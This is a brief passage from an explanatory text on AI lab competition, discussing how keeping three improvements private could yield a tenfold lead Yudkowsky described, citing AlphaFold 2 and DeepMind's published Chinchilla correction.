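A lab that found all three and kept them private could reach the tenfold lead Yudkowsky described without any single large discovery. He cited AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding system, as an example of a lab combining many pieces that others had left scattered around the field. DeepMind published its Chinchilla correction, however, so rivals could use it at once.
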